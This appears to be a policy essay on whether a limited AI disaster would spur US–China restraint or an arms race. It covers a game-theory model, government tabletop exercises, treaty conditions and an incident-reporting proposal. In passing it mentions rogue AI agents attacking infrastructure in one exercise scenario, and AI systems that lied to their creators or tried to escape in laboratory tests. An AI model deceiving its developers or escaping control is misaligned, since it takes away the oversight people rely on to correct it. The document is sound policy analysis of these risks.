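The most important assumption is that neither country can rely on the other to wait. In the table, both would be better off if neither deployed. Suppose both countries had originally put D at only 100. Deploying would then be worth 80 − 20 − 10 = 50, and a country would deploy even if its rival had promised to wait. If a warning shot raised D to 500, deploying would be worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and a country would prefer to wait if it was sure its rival would too. So with an enforceable agreement, raising both countries' estimates of D could lead them to wait instead of deploying.

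According to Tan, a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for American defence agencies, gives a more hopeful result than his own. In the RAND model, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because countries in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while those in his are already racing. But an agreement reached during a race could also make restraint stable if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

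That condition is hard to meet, because training an AI model produces no explosion that other countries could detect. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 relied on detecting a hydrogen bomb test from abroad. Tan also expects monitoring to work better early in a race than near the end, when a country that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The winner-takes-all assumption is easier to doubt. In the example, following becomes better than leading once the follower's share exceeds about 44 per cent. At a July 2026 war game about Taiwan, Representative Michael McCaul said China was "three to five months behind" the United States (Defense One, 2026). A follower that close might keep much of the benefit, unless the first AGI improved itself so quickly that a lead of a few months brought lasting dominance. Tan suggests a treaty to share the profits.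 D would still cancel out under such a treaty, so a warning shot would help only if it persuaded governments to sign.

A survivable disaster may also hurt one country more than the other. Three Mile Island, for example, alarmed Pennsylvania far more than the Soviet Union. If the leader lost 350 more than the follower in a disaster, the advantage of leading in the example would vanish. Tan proposes creating such an imbalance by requiring developers to deposit money before deploying an AGI. They would lose the deposit if the system had no independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit is 2D, so that the leader takes both countries' losses into account. He concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some recklessness. A national regulator could demand a deposit from companies, but no authority could demand one from the United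 States or China.

Tan's model treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it cannot predict which agency would gain from a shock. But it suggests why capability agencies have an easier case than safety institutions. They only have to point to the rival country, while a safety institution must also explain why that rival would wait. The American scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had the same difficulty.

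### What officials did in simulated AI emergencies

By the autumn of 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions of AI crisis exercises across nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of the sessions. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They played cabinet-level members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

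The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. Their advice depended on whom they suspected:

- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
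- If an AI had acted by itself, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks.

A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so an early mistake about the culprit would do serious harm. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They wanted ways to analyse AI models quickly, shut down vulnerable machines and attack the rogue AI, and their suggestions included electromagnetic pulse weapons. In every session, some players also wanted plans to keep developing AI during the attack, because they thought only AI could defend against AI. The published list of needs doesn't include licensing or pre-release testing, though people in the middle of an attack would naturally leave such measures for later.

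A foreign breakthrough divided players more sharply. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have already built it and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Since the players disagreed despite facing the same facts, the outcome of a real meeting might depend on who was invited.

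*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten further sessions in which 119 participants responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus. Players gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning, and also asked for more intelligence and counterintelligence. Much of this would protect the public without restraining the technology, as happened after the anthrax letters.

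Safety institutions fared better in European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and they wanted independent experts who could test the model. They also saw the crisis as a chance to build lasting institutions.

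One likely reason for the difference is that the culprits were criminals misusing a domestic product, so there was no rival state to confront. The organisers may also have influenced the result, since Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models itself, helped develop the exercises. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and run, and the officials lost most of their control over how people used it.

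Other exercises show how much the organiser's choice of scenario shapes the remedy:

- In June 2024 CISA ran the first federal simulation of an attack on an AI system, with companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that participants expected such an attack to need a different response from an ordinary hack.
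- In April 2025 attendees at a Washington symposium played agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as China. They faced unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs that China might have AGI. One of them, quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), found "no plan, no manual" for any of it.
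- On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its break-in, members of two House committees defended American ports and railways against an AI agent playing China during a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, by the Washington think tank that ran the game, recommends stronger cyber defences and closer study of how adversaries use AI. It does not recommend restraining American developers.

These games are weak evidence about who would win a real contest for money and power. RAND's designers assigned players to the National Security Council, so the exercises cannot show that a president would choose that council to lead. A session lasts two hours, and no company lobbies, no congressional committee objects and no one has to secure funding. Players also know that no one will hold them to their advice. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises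 are more useful for finding gaps, and players in different countries and scenarios kept asking for an independent way to judge an AI system and a plan agreed in advance.

### What analysts expect from a warning shot

People who hope for a warning shot think AI risk is too abstract to move politicians until something goes visibly wrong. Tan cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that a limited disaster would lead countries to cooperate and put safety ahead of speed. Chernobyl is the usual precedent, though the treaties that followed it did not require any country to close a reactor.

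Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, but they doubt that a shock would be enough to bring it about. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the country urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

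Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people become used to warnings. Around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the public hardly reacted. Their other example is COVID-19, where even the possibility that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic did not lead to a global ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

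Scientists still disagree about where COVID came from, which weakens it as an example. A disaster that investigators clearly traced to an AI system would be a fairer test. Yudkowsky and Soares also set a high standard for success. They would consider a new licensing agency inadequate if companies could still build superintelligence, while someone less worried about extinction might call the same agency a major reform.

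They do not rule out a strong response. After September 11, officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the attacks to justify an invasion, although Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. This is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window, and it implies that the response depends less on the size of the disaster than on who is ready to use it to push for a policy.

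Tan argues most clearly that a warning shot could feed a race, and the players who wanted to outpace China's AGI programme behaved as he would expect. Advice to the US government often supports both military AI and safety. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends looking for military uses of AGI, including a possible "wonder weapon", and preparing for a loss of control. A government that followed all of this advice would strengthen its capability agencies whatever it did for safety.

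Some campaigners think politicians could act before any disaster, because AI threatens their own lives too. They note that governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons before the first explosion. But that early understanding mainly led to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb first.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Comparisons of past disasters suggest that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement when a trusted body that can bring governments together already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are roughly aligned, and a workable solution is ready. Chernobyl met these conditions well enough to produce two modest treaties.

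Protecting the ozone layer is the best example of success. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. The industry resisted regulation for about a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. COVID-19 did far more immediate harm, but negotiators needed over three years to reach a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

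| Condition | Ozone layer | COVID-19 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body | UN Environment Programme | World Health Organization | National testing institutes, but no comparable world body |
| Clear cause | Growing evidence against CFCs | Origin disputed | Hard to divide blame between model, user and developer |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Likely in a large cyberattack |
| Aligned interests | Yes, once the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes | Partly, but countries competed for vaccines | Weak between the United States and China |
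| Ready solution | Substitutes, and a treaty that governments could tighten later | Vaccines, but no agreed way to share them | Testing and incident reports, but no proven control of much stronger systems |

AI does badly on most of these conditions, although a new disaster could quickly change governments' interests. The list comes from a few famous cases and its conditions overlap, so it is more useful for identifying obstacles to a treaty than for estimating its odds. A government can strengthen its own regulator without meeting most of the conditions, as the United States did after Three Mile Island.

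### Deciding who responds before the crisis

Several exercises ended with players wishing that someone had settled roles and thresholds beforehand. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a law that would settle these in advance for frontier models in public use. The proposal has three phases and borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

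In the preparatory phase, a company must write a "national security case" before it releases a model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not create an unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a programmer with no security training break into real systems. If such a programmer breaks in with the model's help, the company must report an incident even if nobody was harmed. The definition therefore covers near misses, such as the one in Ohio before Three Mile Island.

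The rapid response phase begins when the company discovers the incident. The company must notify a government agency within 24 hours, while the Kill Switch Act now before Congress would allow 15 days. The agency can coordinate an emergency effort to contain the harm.

In the last phase, which Ortega calls hardening defences, the agency investigates. It can test the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings and read the company's technical documents. It can then require every relevant developer, not only the one that had the incident, to improve its safety and security procedures.

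Like the Kill Switch Act, the regime might not have covered OpenAI's July break-in, which happened during internal testing. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write similar cases for models they use internally. A 24-hour deadline is also of little use if a company takes a week to notice what its model has done.

Ortega's outline gives these powers to "a government agency" without naming one, and the choice of agency would largely determine who gained. He bases the proposal partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which are civilian regulators. If Congress chose CAISI or a new regulator, it would create a safety institution with far more authority over AI companies than any the United States has had. If it chose the NSA, that agency would receive prompt reports of newly discovered hacking abilities and access to the models that have them,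 which would increase the conflict between its testing and its spying. The phrase "national security" in the proposal's title makes choosing the NSA easier to justify.

Dividing the work could reduce this problem. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Congress could similarly let a civilian body receive the reports, order the changes and ask the NSA for technical help. Congress could also forbid the NSA to use what it learned for spying.
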